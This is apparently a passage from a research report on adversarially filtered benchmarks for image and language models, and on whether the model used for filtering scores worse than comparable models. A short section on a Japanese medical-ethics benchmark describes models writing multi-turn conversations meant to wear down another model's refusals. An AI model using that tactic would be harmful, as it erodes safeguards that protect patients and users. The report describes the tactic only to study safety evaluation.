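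All seven detectors in the comparison were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds and names objects correctly without adding false boxes. The scores in the last column don't count false boxes on objects outside COCO's 80 kinds.

| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | Ignoring objects outside COCO's kinds |
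|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D7 (filter model) | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |

D7, the model used to select the pictures, scores 4 points higher than D4 on COCO, but 1.4 points lower on the selected pictures and 3 points lower in the last column. D7 still scores above zero because a picture needed only one bad error to qualify, and D7 may find the other objects in it.

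Still, all but the weakest detectors share most of the drop. D7 lost 75% of its COCO score, while D4, D2, YOLOv3 and RetinaNet each lost 70% to 72%. One reason is their training data. COCO has no fish category, so detectors trained on it never learned to label sharks as fish, and D7 labeled one shark an airplane.

The pictures are ones that D7 got wrong, so D7 is the one detector that can't be compared fairly with the older Faster R-CNN. Lau and colleagues make that comparison, note that the two score about the same, and conclude that the latest detectors are no more robust. D4 represents the newer design better, and it beats Faster R-CNN by 1.5 points, or by 7 points in the last column.

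### Pairs that CLIP matched wrongly

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses pairs of captioned photographs. A CLIP-type model should score each picture as more similar to its own caption than to the other caption, and each caption as more similar to its own picture. The team collected Flickr pairs that both an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 and BLIP-2 matched wrongly. Annotators removed pairs in which one caption fitted both pictures, leaving 1,200.

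A model gets a point for a pair only if it gets all four comparisons right. The team selected pairs on which the OpenCLIP filter model got at least one comparison wrong, so that model would score zero, and the team left it out of the published results.

| Model | Pairs matched correctly |
|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (filter model) | 0% by construction |
| Random guessing | 16.7% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, OpenAI's data | 12.2% |
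| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 23.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp data | 21.8% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 21.0% |
| SigLIP ViT-L | 31.2% |
| SigLIP, largest version | 42.1% |

Random guessing beats the filter model by 17 points here, so a model can outscore a filter model without any ability. Two models with the same design as the filter model but different training data score only 5 to 7 points above guessing, so most of the filter model's failures transferred to them. ViT-bigG/14 is about six times as large and does no better. SigLIP does better, but without scores on unselected pairs it is hard to tell whether it is more capable or just makes different mistakes from CLIP.

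The main part of the benchmark does include such a comparison. For both the wrongly matched Flickr pairs and random pairs, GPT-4 wrote questions whose answers differ between the two pictures. A model must answer two questions correctly for both pictures. GPT-4o scored 72.5% on the random pairs and 38.3% on the selected ones, while LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, scored 86.0% on the random pairs and 15.9% on the selected ones. Neither model was used to select the pairs, yet both did far worse on the selected ones, and their ranking reversed.

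Much of this drop probably occurred because the selected questions are harder. CLIP tends to confuse pictures that look alike, and questions about similar pictures are harder for any model. LLaVA-NeXT also contains a CLIP image encoder and might have inherited some of its mistakes. Inherited mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-VL, which uses other encoders, scored 15.2% on the selected pairs, while InternLM-XC2, which also has a CLIP encoder, scored 29.0%. On the full benchmark, OpenAI's later o3 reached 55.1%, compared with 39.6% for GPT-4o and 92.1% for people.

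### The missing rerun of ImageNet-A

Nobody appears to have published a study that repeats ImageNet-A's filtering on the same source images with a later model. CounterAnimal's two versions come closest, but they select backgrounds rather than individual images. Filtering with CLIP would produce a second set, made up of images that CLIP misclassifies, and researchers could then test ResNet-50 on it.

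The two scores together would show how much better CLIP really is on the source pool. Let $a$ and $b$ be the error rates of ResNet-50 and CLIP on the pool, $s_B$ CLIP's score on ResNet-50's failures, and $s_A$ ResNet-50's score on CLIP's failures. Both sets contain every picture that both models get wrong, so $a(1-s_B)=b(1-s_A)$, and therefore

$$\frac{b}{a}=\frac{1-s_B}{1-s_A}.$$

CLIP scores 77% on ImageNet-A. If ResNet-50 scored zero on the images in the original pool that CLIP got wrong, CLIP would make only 23% as many errors as ResNet-50 on the whole pool, and its entire ImageNet-A score would reflect progress. If ResNet-50 scored 50% on those images, CLIP would make 46% as many errors. If ResNet-50 also scored 77%, the two models would be equally accurate on the pool, and CLIP's ImageNet-A score would come entirely from the images having been selected against ResNet-50 instead of CLIP.

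The equation assumes that each set keeps every failure of its filter model. ImageNet-A's 15% rule, cap on repeated confusions and manual selection break that assumption, so anyone rerunning the procedure would need to record both models' results before those steps.

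## What became of language benchmarks filtered against one model?

Models soon caught up with filtered language tests too. SWAG, the test of caption endings, came out in August 2018 with a best score of 59%, and two months later a new model scored 86%. Taori and colleagues cited this jump as a parallel to ImageNet-A and further evidence that a filtered test can be hard for only one existing class of models. SWAG fits that description, but a machine wrote its wrong endings, which made it easy in a way that a set of real photographs can't be.

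### How SWAG worked

Each of SWAG's 113,000 questions gives one sentence from a video caption, the first words of the next sentence and four possible endings. In one question, a woman on stage takes a seat at a piano. The most likely ending is that she sets her fingers on the keys, and one of the wrong endings is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

The filtering used four shallow classifiers, all limited to stylistic clues. One used only the lengths of the texts and how predictable they were to a language model. Another averaged numerical representations of the words, and a third detected short word sequences. The fourth processed the sentence with all but the 100 most common words replaced by their parts of speech.

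Zellers and colleagues then trained stronger models on SWAG's 73,000 training questions. The best model combined ESIM, a design for comparing two sentences, with ELMo, a set of word representations taken from a language model. It scored 59.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Five crowd workers scored 88% by majority vote, and an expert, the paper's first author, scored 85%. Both human scores come from only 100 questions, so each could be off by 6 or 7 points.

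BERT is a Google language model first trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia and a large collection of books. *BERT* (2018) reports that the model scored 86.3% after further training on SWAG, and that OpenAI's GPT scored 78.0%. GPT came out in June 2018, before SWAG, and scored 19 points higher than the best model the SWAG team tried. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, later reached 89.9%, according to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019).

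BERT also outperformed ELMo-based models on unfiltered tests. On MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, a model built on ELMo scored 76.4% and BERT scored 86.7%, a gain of 10 points that cut errors by 44%. On SWAG, BERT gained 27 points over ESIM with ELMo and cut errors by 66%. BERT was a real improvement, but SWAG made the improvement look larger. The usual advantage of not being the filter model can't explain the larger gain on SWAG, because ELMo wasn't used to filter SWAG either.

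### Why BERT solved SWAG

Three of SWAG's four creators helped work out what had happened. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested BERT on versions of SWAG with some of the information removed.

| What BERT was given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full question | 86.7% |
| The four endings without the context | 74.8% |
| The endings without the context, with their words shuffled | 60.4% |

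Even without context or word order, BERT did slightly better than ESIM with ELMo had done on complete questions. Since it is hardly possible to work out what happens next in a video from such input, BERT had evidently learned which words were typical of the machine-written endings.

The 74.8% is weaker evidence of this, because some wrong endings make no sense in any context and a person could reject them too. The SWAG team had asked workers why the right ending was better than a wrong one that ESIM with ELMo had chosen. About a third of the reasons were that the wrong ending was badly formed or implausible in any context.

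In the original SWAG results, a model that saw only the endings scored about 43%, well above chance. The SWAG paper said that subtle clues probably remained because its filter looked only at style. BERT could learn such clues from the training questions. It needed more than 16,000 questions to approach human accuracy, but only 64 to beat ESIM with ELMo. It is hard to learn a generator's habits from 64 examples, so BERT probably already had some useful knowledge.

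To test whether a better filter would have kept SWAG difficult, HellaSwag filtered endings from SWAG's original generator again with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. The old generator left traces in nearly everything it wrote, so replacing one of its endings with another didn't help. When GPT wrote the endings, the same filter pushed BERT's accuracy below 30%. SWAG's weakness therefore lay in its generator as well as in its filter models.

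A classifier can't find the right answer in ImageNet-A by spotting which option a machine wrote, because all the pictures are real photographs and the possible answers are class names.

### HellaSwag: a better generator and a stronger filter

For HellaSwag, the team used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. They kept the web video captions, dropped the film captions, and added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. The finished set has 70,000 questions.

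On WikiHow passages, filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. A longer ending gives the generator more chances to make a mistake that a model can detect, but it also makes the mistake easier for people to see. The team chose two sentences, a length at which people recognized most wrong endings as absurd but BERT often failed to reject them.

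After the initial filtering of the shorter video captions, BERT scored 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because many of the machine-written endings were sensible. Workers replaced the realistic endings over several rounds, and the team kept the questions on which people agreed most. In the finished test, people scored 94.0% on the video captions and BERT scored 51.7%. As with ImageNet-A, selection by people raised human accuracy, but here it also made the test easier for the filter model.

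| Model | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT | 78.0% | 41.7% |
| BERT-Large | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| People | 88% | 95.6% |

HellaSwag was filtered against BERT-Large, but BERT-Large still came first on it, whereas ImageNet-A's filter model scores zero on ImageNet-A. This is partly because HellaSwag's filter, like SWAG's, replaced endings instead of deleting questions and trained a new model for each round.

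Zellers and colleagues concluded that endings selected against BERT were hard for every other model as well. The results support this for ESIM with ELMo, whose score fell 26 points even though it was not used to build the benchmark. GPT is a less neutral comparison because it generated the benchmark's wrong endings. Experiments that vary the filter model measure more directly how much, if at all, a model's score drops when it is the filter.

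The team also tested how well models trained on one set did on the other. A BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, about 12 points below one trained on HellaSwag itself. The SWAG-trained model scored 28% on the WikiHow questions, barely above guessing. The team took this as a sign that solving SWAG had required little general common sense.

The result also has a less damning explanation. HellaSwag tested a BERT trained on SWAG with wrong endings that the team had selected because they fooled BERT, and with text from how-to articles, which SWAG does not contain. In the other direction, a BERT trained on HellaSwag still scored roughly 70% on SWAG, about 15 points below one trained on SWAG.

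### The case for benchmarks that change

Zellers and colleagues argued that a benchmark "must evolve together with the evolving state-of-the-art". Once models solve HellaSwag, they wrote, researchers should use the best generator and filter model then available to build another test in the same format. They would count the task itself as solved, rather than one data set, only when researchers could no longer build such a test.

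This makes the standard for success depend on text generators. The method needs a generator that writes endings people reject and a filter model that often fails to detect their flaws. If generators improve until nearly all their endings are sensible, the method will run out of wrong answers, whether or not models understand everyday events. The team accepted this dependence and expected the task to remain unsolved for as long as text generation did.

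The HellaSwag paper also estimated how much computing it would take to match people on the benchmark. Extending the trend from the models of the time gave a billion hours on one graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, if algorithms and hardware didn't improve, but models matched people much sooner.

### WinoGrande: questions written by people

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, avoided machine-written text because a model can learn to recognise it. They paid people to write pairs of sentences, each with a blank and two possible fillers. In one example, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to choose which of them has less time to get ready for school. Within a pair, changing a word such as "less" to "more" reverses the answer.

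After other workers had checked the questions, 53,000 remained. The team set aside 6,000 of these to train RoBERTa, then used RoBERTa's features to run AFLite on the rest. AFLite kept 12,282. One question it removed describes a climber who can manage only beginner walls and another who climbs advanced ones, and asks which was weak. A model can answer by matching negative words with negative words, without knowing anything about climbing.

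RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, BERT 64.9% and people 94.0%, while guessing would average 50%. The model used to filter the test, RoBERTa, again did better than one that was not used, BERT, this time by 14 points.

However, RoBERTa reached its score by training on about 41,000 questions, most of which AFLite had rejected from the test. When trained only on the 9,248 training questions that survived filtering, it did no better than guessing. RoBERTa therefore learned something from the rejected questions that helped it on the hard ones. That could be general knowledge or weaker versions of the same cues, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

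### How the later scores rose

HellaSwag didn't stay hard for long. In the summer of 2019, within a few months of its release, Facebook reported 85.2% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT-Large, the model used to filter HellaSwag, so more training alone was enough to raise accuracy by 38 points. In March 2023, OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4, which matches human accuracy.

WinoGrande's scores rose more slowly. OpenAI reported a score of 87.5% for GPT-4. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that a model with 31 billion parameters from Google's Gemma family scored 91.6% on a sample of 500 questions. That is slightly below the 94.0% for people, but the sample is small enough that the true difference could be close to zero.

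The same Gemma model scored 75.6% on HellaSwag, 20 points below GPT-4's score three years earlier. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, and how researchers pose the questions can change a score considerably. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 in two ways. It got about 84% right when they took the ending to which it assigned the highest probability as its answer, and about 92% when they showed it all four endings together and had it name one.

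*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) lists HellaSwag among benchmarks widely regarded as saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the leading models. It ranks HellaSwag 142nd for remaining usefulness, just below GSM8K (140th), a set of school mathematics problems that nobody filtered against a model.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. The most consistent predictors of saturation were the benchmark's age and the size of its test set. HellaSwag's eventual saturation is therefore weak evidence about filtering, and the 38-point rise in its first few months is more informative.

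### The generator's traces return

GPT's endings were natural enough to mislead BERT in 2019, but later models flag many of them as odd. Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, and compared a sample of its judgments with people's. Gemini judged at least one wrong ending utterly implausible in 85.1% of questions. In one such ending, the way to improve a car seat's colour is to choose vinyl, vinyl, vinyl or vinyl. It also found grammatical errors or typos in the wrong endings of 68.6% of questions, but in only 24.1% of the right endings.

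Chizhov and colleagues then removed the context, much as the HellaSwag team had done with SWAG. The accuracies below are derived from their breakdown of right and wrong answers. For the first two rows, the researchers counted the ending with the highest probability under the model as its answer. For the last two, they gave the model all the endings and had it name one.

| Model and method | With the context | Without the context |
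|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, most probable ending | 84% | 62% |
| OLMo 2, most probable ending | 87% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5, naming an ending | 92% | 70% |
| OLMo 2, naming an ending | 86% | 50% |

Guessing would give 25%, so these models can often pick the right ending without the text that comes before it, as BERT could on SWAG. BERT had trained on SWAG questions, whereas the researchers gave these models no special training for HellaSwag.

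Chizhov and colleagues found that an average of 68% of answers stayed the same without the context, across all the models and methods they tested, and concluded that the context plays no decisive part in most questions. That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports, because a model may use the context when it has it and still choose the answer it would have chosen from the endings alone. The drop of 22 to 36 points in the table shows that the context matters for a substantial minority of questions.

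Some of the filter's effect also seems to remain. For a quarter of the questions, none of ten models picked the right ending without the context, whereas ten models guessing independently at random would all miss only about 6% of the questions. Models given only the endings therefore still rate many of GPT's wrong endings above the real one.

Models may have memorised HellaSwag's validation set, which is public and which many developers use in place of the hidden test set. Chizhov and colleagues argue that memorisation isn't the main reason answers stay the same, because wrong answers often stay the same too. But memorisation could still be one cause of high scores on the full questions, especially for models whose training data is secret.

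WinoGrande passes the same check. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 58.9% with the sentence and 49.8% without it, which is no better than guessing. On HellaSwag, its score fell only from 79.2% to 64.6%. WinoGrande's options are single words or names, so they contain little that could give the answer away. Later models' progress on WinoGrande can't come from cues in the answers alone, although the sentences could still contain cues that AFLite missed.

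### Comparing the rises with ImageNet-A's

The table compares the main scores. The early score for ImageNet-A is from the retrained ResNet-50, and the early score for each other test is the best one in the paper that introduced it.

| Test | Early score | People | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG (2018) | 59.2% | 88% | 86.3% in 2018, 89.9% in 2019 |
| HellaSwag (2019) | 47.3% | 95.6% | 85.2% in 2019, 95.3% in 2023 |
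| ImageNet-A (2019) | 2.2% | about 90% | 61.0% in 2019, 83.7% in 2020, 90.2% in 2022 |
| WinoGrande (2019) | 79.1% | 94.0% | 87.5% in 2023, 91.6% in 2026 |

Scores rose fastest on SWAG, where BERT closed 94% of the gap to human performance in two months. On ImageNet-A, the best network closed about 93% of the gap in roughly a year. RoBERTa closed 78% of the gap on HellaSwag within months, but the rest took longer to close.

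The image and language benchmarks are most alike in the kind of model that caught up. GPT, BERT and RoBERTa were trained on large collections of ordinary text, and the network that scored 61.0% on ImageNet-A was trained on Instagram pictures. That network and RoBERTa were each close in design to the model used to filter the test. In both fields, then, broader training was enough for a large gain on a filtered test, without a new kind of network.

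SWAG is a weaker parallel for explaining why ImageNet-A scores rose. SWAG came with tens of thousands of training questions made in the same way as its test questions, so a model could score well by learning to recognise machine-written endings. ImageNet-A has no machine-made answers and no training set. The two-month rise in SWAG scores therefore doesn't show how much of ImageNet-A's rise came from testing models other than the one it was filtered against. HellaSwag has some of the same problem.

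WinoGrande is closer to ImageNet-A in that people wrote its questions and the filter only deleted examples, yet its scores rose the most slowly. Taori and colleagues had wondered whether AFLite, run on a ResNet-50's features, would also produce a test that later models quickly solve. WinoGrande's results suggest that a quick rise isn't inevitable. But its filter was much milder than ImageNet-A's, and RoBERTa already scored 79.1% when the test came out, so later models had far less room to gain.

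## Does the filter model suffer more than its peers?

The filter model usually loses a few points more than comparable models, but this extra loss is much smaller than the loss they all share. Measuring it requires a controlled test that changes only the filter model and keeps the source pool and the tested models fixed. Most such tests use language benchmarks.

### Eighteen filter models on four datasets

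Phang and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this question. They used 18 language models, ranging from a small one trained on only a million words to versions of DeBERTa, a refinement of BERT, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They filtered the validation sets of MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, against each model in turn, then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

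Phang and colleagues filtered with a variant of AFLite. They trained its simple classifiers only on training examples, then used them to filter the validation set, whereas Le Bras and colleagues had filtered their training and test examples together. In most cases, the first round alone deleted more than half of the examples. The tested models learned from the ordinary, unfiltered training data, so hard examples were concentrated only in the test, as they were for ResNet-50 with ImageNet-A.

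No model was tested on data filtered with its exact parameters. The team trained one copy on a small part of the data to do the filtering (10% for MNLI and SNLI) and tested separate copies trained on nearly all of it. But all the copies started from the same base model, which had already been trained on general text, so they were more alike than two ResNet-50s trained from different random starts.

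Stronger filter models made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. When the strongest, a large DeBERTa, was used for filtering, none scored above 45% on the remaining examples, where guessing among the three labels would give 33%. SNLI scores also fell almost to chance. On the two common-sense tests, most models still scored far above chance, perhaps because they had not mastered the full tests, so the simple classifiers had fewer easy examples to find.

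The other models would have kept their ordinary scores if their errors had been independent of the filter model's. Their scores fell too, so most of the loss was shared. The weakest models were a partial exception, since their scores rose slightly on three of the four datasets as the filter model got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. Filtering with a weak model keeps the examples that break those rules, which other weak models also get wrong. A strong filter model gets those examples right, so AFLite deletes them.

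### Falling ranks

The filtered tests also changed the order of the models. On MNLI and SNLI, the ranking varied greatly with the choice of strong filter model. On the common-sense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact order changed with the filter. No model rose in the ranking on the test filtered with its own base model, and nearly every model dropped several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

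Phang and colleagues offer two explanations for the unstable order. Adversarial filtering may produce tests that are unreliable for comparing models. Or the surviving examples may be so hard that most models are close to guessing and a little luck determines their ranks. With the strongest filters on MNLI and SNLI, all 18 models score between about 35% and 45%. If their scores were evenly spread, adjacent models would be about 0.6 points apart, or six questions in a test of 1,000.

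Across the four datasets, a model's rank only ever fell on the test filtered against it. Luck can change the ranks, but if the order were random, a model that ranked 14th on the full set would usually move up. This is good evidence that filtering lowers the filter model's score more than its peers' scores. Ranks are a poor measure of how much more, because when neighbours are 0.6 points apart, a model can fall five places by losing 3 points.

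### Disputed labels

Some of the shared loss comes from the labels. Five people labelled each validation example in MNLI and SNLI, and the official label was the one that at least three of them chose. Phang and colleagues used these votes to see what kind of example survives filtering.

| Examples | Agreement on MNLI | Agreement on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full validation set | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| Kept with the weakest filter model | 87.2% | 85.8% |
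| Kept with BERT-Large | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Kept with RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Kept with the strongest filter model | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Deleted in the first round with the strongest filter model | 90.6% | 89.6% |

Every example has at least three matching votes, so agreement can't go below 60%. At 73% agreement, more than a quarter of the votes differed from the official label.

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more votes on such examples and scoring models on how well they predict the split in votes. Disputed labels lower every model's score, so they are a poor explanation for why one model loses more than the others. When all the models lose accuracy, though, the cause may be disputed labels rather than a weakness they share.

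### Questions written to fool RoBERTa

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on Adversarial NLI, which has the same format as SNLI. Workers wrote its questions to fool BERT-Large in round 1 and RoBERTa-Large in rounds 2 and 3. The team trained all 18 models only on MNLI and SNLI. In round 1, about half the models scored at chance, and the stronger ones did clearly better. In rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at chance, the largest DeBERTas scored above it, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it.

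RoBERTa-Large did worse than guessing because the workers had found questions it got wrong. The team trained its own copy of RoBERTa-Large, so the weakness must lie at least partly in the base model, not just in the copy the workers faced.

The pattern was similar but milder on AdversarialQA, a set of reading questions that people wrote against three different models. Only two of the 18 tested models had been targets in either collection, so this evidence is more limited than the evidence from filtering.

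### BERT and RoBERTa as each other's control

A table of SNLI results from Le Bras and colleagues shows the penalty in points. They made three filtered versions of SNLI, using an ESIM model with older word representations for the first, BERT for the second and RoBERTa for the third. For each version, they trained new models on the filtered training examples and tested them on the filtered test examples.

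| Model | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 training examples | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.7% | 86.0% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

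Changing the filter from ESIM to BERT lowers BERT's score by 12.9 points and RoBERTa's by 7.5. Changing it from BERT to RoBERTa lowers RoBERTa's score by 8.8 points and BERT's by 4.8. Both times, the model that becomes the filter loses more than the other, by 5.4 and 4.0 points respectively.

In the second move, however, RoBERTa replaces BERT as the filter model, so the 4-point difference includes both RoBERTa's new penalty and the removal of BERT's. If the two penalties are equal, each is 2 points. The table is therefore consistent with a penalty of about 2 to 5 points.

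RoBERTa still ranks first on the SNLI test set filtered against it. It leads BERT by 5.6 points there, compared with 1.3 points on the full set. When BERT was the filter model, RoBERTa's lead was 9.6 points. Filtering increased RoBERTa's real advantage by more than the penalty for being the filter model reduced it.

A strong filter model can lose less than its weaker peers and still lose more than it would have if another model had done the filtering, so using only one filter model would have hidden this penalty. Between full SNLI and the version filtered with RoBERTa, RoBERTa loses the least, at 30.0 points, against 34.3 for BERT and 36.8 for ESIM with ELMo. On MNLI, also filtered with RoBERTa, RoBERTa loses 24.1 points and BERT loses 30.8.

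The shared loss is large partly because the filter removes cues that any of these models can learn. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, which shouldn't be enough to answer, scored 71.5% on full SNLI but 48.4% on the version filtered with RoBERTa. Disputed labels also contribute. Human scores, which come from the same five votes per example that Phang and colleagues used, fall with each stronger filter model.

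The shrinking training set is a possible confounder, though probably a minor one. Cutting the training data from 550,000 examples to a random 92,000 lowered BERT's score by 3.7 points and RoBERTa's by 4.3. The much smaller cuts between one filter and the next should lower scores less and affect both models about equally. But filtered examples are less repetitive than random ones, so losing some of them may matter more.

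### TruthfulQA's two halves

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that tempt people into false answers, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The researchers tried the early questions on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 filtered questions. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model.

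Human judges rated how true each answer was, and the table gives their average ratings as percentages. The figures for the filtered half were calculated from the published averages for all questions and for the unfiltered ones.

| Model | Unfiltered questions | Filtered questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (filter model) | 28.4% | 14.4% | 14.0 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 25.8% | 21.7% | 4.1 |
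| GPT-J, 6 billion | 28.7% | 23.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 29.8% | 28.9% | 0.9 |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion | 37.5% | 39.6% | −2.1 |

GPT-J is an open model similar to GPT-3 but trained on different text. The two models score the same on the unfiltered questions, but GPT-J scores 9 points higher on the filtered ones. This is close to the hypothetical case of two equally accurate models, only one of which was used for the filtering.

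Each half has only a few hundred questions, so the 9-point figure could be off by several points either way. Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered half after learning what fooled GPT-3, rather than drawing it at random from the same pool. It may therefore also be somewhat harder for GPT-3, in which case the true penalty is larger than measured. The scoring also counts "I have no comment" as true, which raises the scores of models that avoid the question.

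How much lower GPT-3 scored on the filtered half depended heavily on the prompt, the text placed before each question. Lin and colleagues had filtered with a prompt made of trivia questions and answers, and with that prompt the difference was 14 points. With four other prompts, and with none at all, it was only 2 to 8 points. The model's parameters were the same each time, so part of the 14-point difference comes from the exact set-up used for filtering rather than from the model's general weaknesses.

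The filter also affected one of the benchmark's best-known results, that larger models are less truthful. The largest GPT-3 scores 7 points lower than the 6.7-billion-parameter version on the filtered questions, but 3 points higher on the unfiltered ones. The rest of the pattern also appears on the unfiltered questions, where the three smaller versions of GPT-3 get less truthful with size, as do GPT-J and its smaller relatives.

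Lin and colleagues also checked whether odd wording caused the failures, but rephrasing the questions barely changed the scores. When they changed one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from false beliefs that are common in the training text, and other models trained on similar text would share those beliefs.

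### Legal questions with the question hidden

Ovcharov's more recent *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) uses 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's exam for candidates to be appeal court judges. A model can identify many of the wrong options without being given the question. Ovcharov tried to remove questions with this flaw by giving Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, in eight random orders, and rejecting any question it got right in at least five of the eight orders.

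The filter kept 8,128 questions. With the question hidden, Haiku scored 20.4% on them, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

Much of this 31-point gap existed before filtering. Ovcharov also tested the models on a sample of 200 rejected questions. Weighting the scores on kept and rejected questions by each group's share of the exam estimates each model's score on the whole exam to within about 2 points.

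| Model, with the question hidden | Whole exam (estimate) | Kept questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filter model) | 39.6% | 20.4% | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 38.8% | 25.7% | 13.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 38.0% | 24.4% | 13.6 |
| Nova Pro | 36.5% | 23.2% | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7% | 23.7% | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 32.0% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 60.3% | 51.5% | 8.8 |

Filtering lowers Haiku's score by about 6 points more than it lowers the scores of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, which were almost as good at picking the right option beforehand. GPT-5.6 leads Haiku by about 21 points on the whole exam and by 31 on the questions the filter kept. So about two-thirds of that 31-point lead reflects a real difference between the models, and the filter added the rest.

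Some models favour certain answer letters, which can raise their scores by luck. Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92% of the questions. Ovcharov therefore calculated the score each model would get from its letter preference alone and used that as its baseline. Haiku scored 4.3 points below its baseline. Of the other 12 models in the main test, ten were within 1.5 points of theirs, while GPT-5.6 was 26.5 points above and Sonnet 4.6 was 8.1 above. In November 2026, Ovcharov tested more models and found Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0 points above its baseline and GPT-5.4 10.5 above. Filtering against Haiku thus made the test hard for models of about its own ability, but not for the strongest ones.

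The exam had been public since July 2024, so later models might have memorised it. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the exam. But it answered those questions no more accurately than the others, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its score.

Models whose guesses resembled Haiku's tended to show a larger gap between rejected and kept questions, as the selection formula predicts. The correlation is 0.89 across the 12 models, but only 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers hardly depended on what the options said. Excluding Llama, GPT-5.6 matched Haiku's choices least often, at 35%. Sonnet 4.6 matched them less often than most of the other models did, although it comes from the same company as Haiku.

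When the models could see the questions, Haiku's extra penalty was hard to detect. It scored 23 points lower on the kept questions than on the rejected ones, while four models of similar ability scored 16 to 25 points lower. The filter was based on Haiku's guesses from the options, not on its knowledge of the law. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on both the kept and rejected questions, so it had nearly solved the filtered exam from the start.

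These results come from one exam and one filter model. Ovcharov didn't repeat the filtering with GPT-5.6 as the filter model, which would have shown how much of its lead remains.

### A filter that could help its own models

Filtering can also favour the models used as filters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests. They kept a request only if at least two of five models refused it. Some of the filter models had therefore already responded correctly to each request in the test, so any bias should raise those models' scores.

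Fifteen models from the five families used for filtering (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) averaged about 7.3 on a ten-point safety scale, while three models from other companies averaged 6.2. One statistical test found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.30), but another method put the gap between 0.03 and 2.11 points. With only three outside models, the comparison could easily miss a moderate advantage.

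Liu and colleagues think the gap reflects real differences in safety. The Claude and GPT models averaged about 8.8, but the Gemini and DeepSeek models scored slightly lower than the outside models, even though their families were also used in the filter. That fits their view, but Gemini and DeepSeek might have scored lower still without the filter. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only filter model among the 15, and it scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. Opus 4.1 may be safer, so this comparison doesn't rule out an advantage from the filter either.

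Several models then turned the requests into longer conversations designed to wear down a model's refusal. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations that a Claude model had written, after adjustment for each model's average and each conversation's difficulty. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. The cause is unknown, but it wasn't selection, since nobody had chosen the conversations because Claude failed on them.

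### How far the penalty carries over to images

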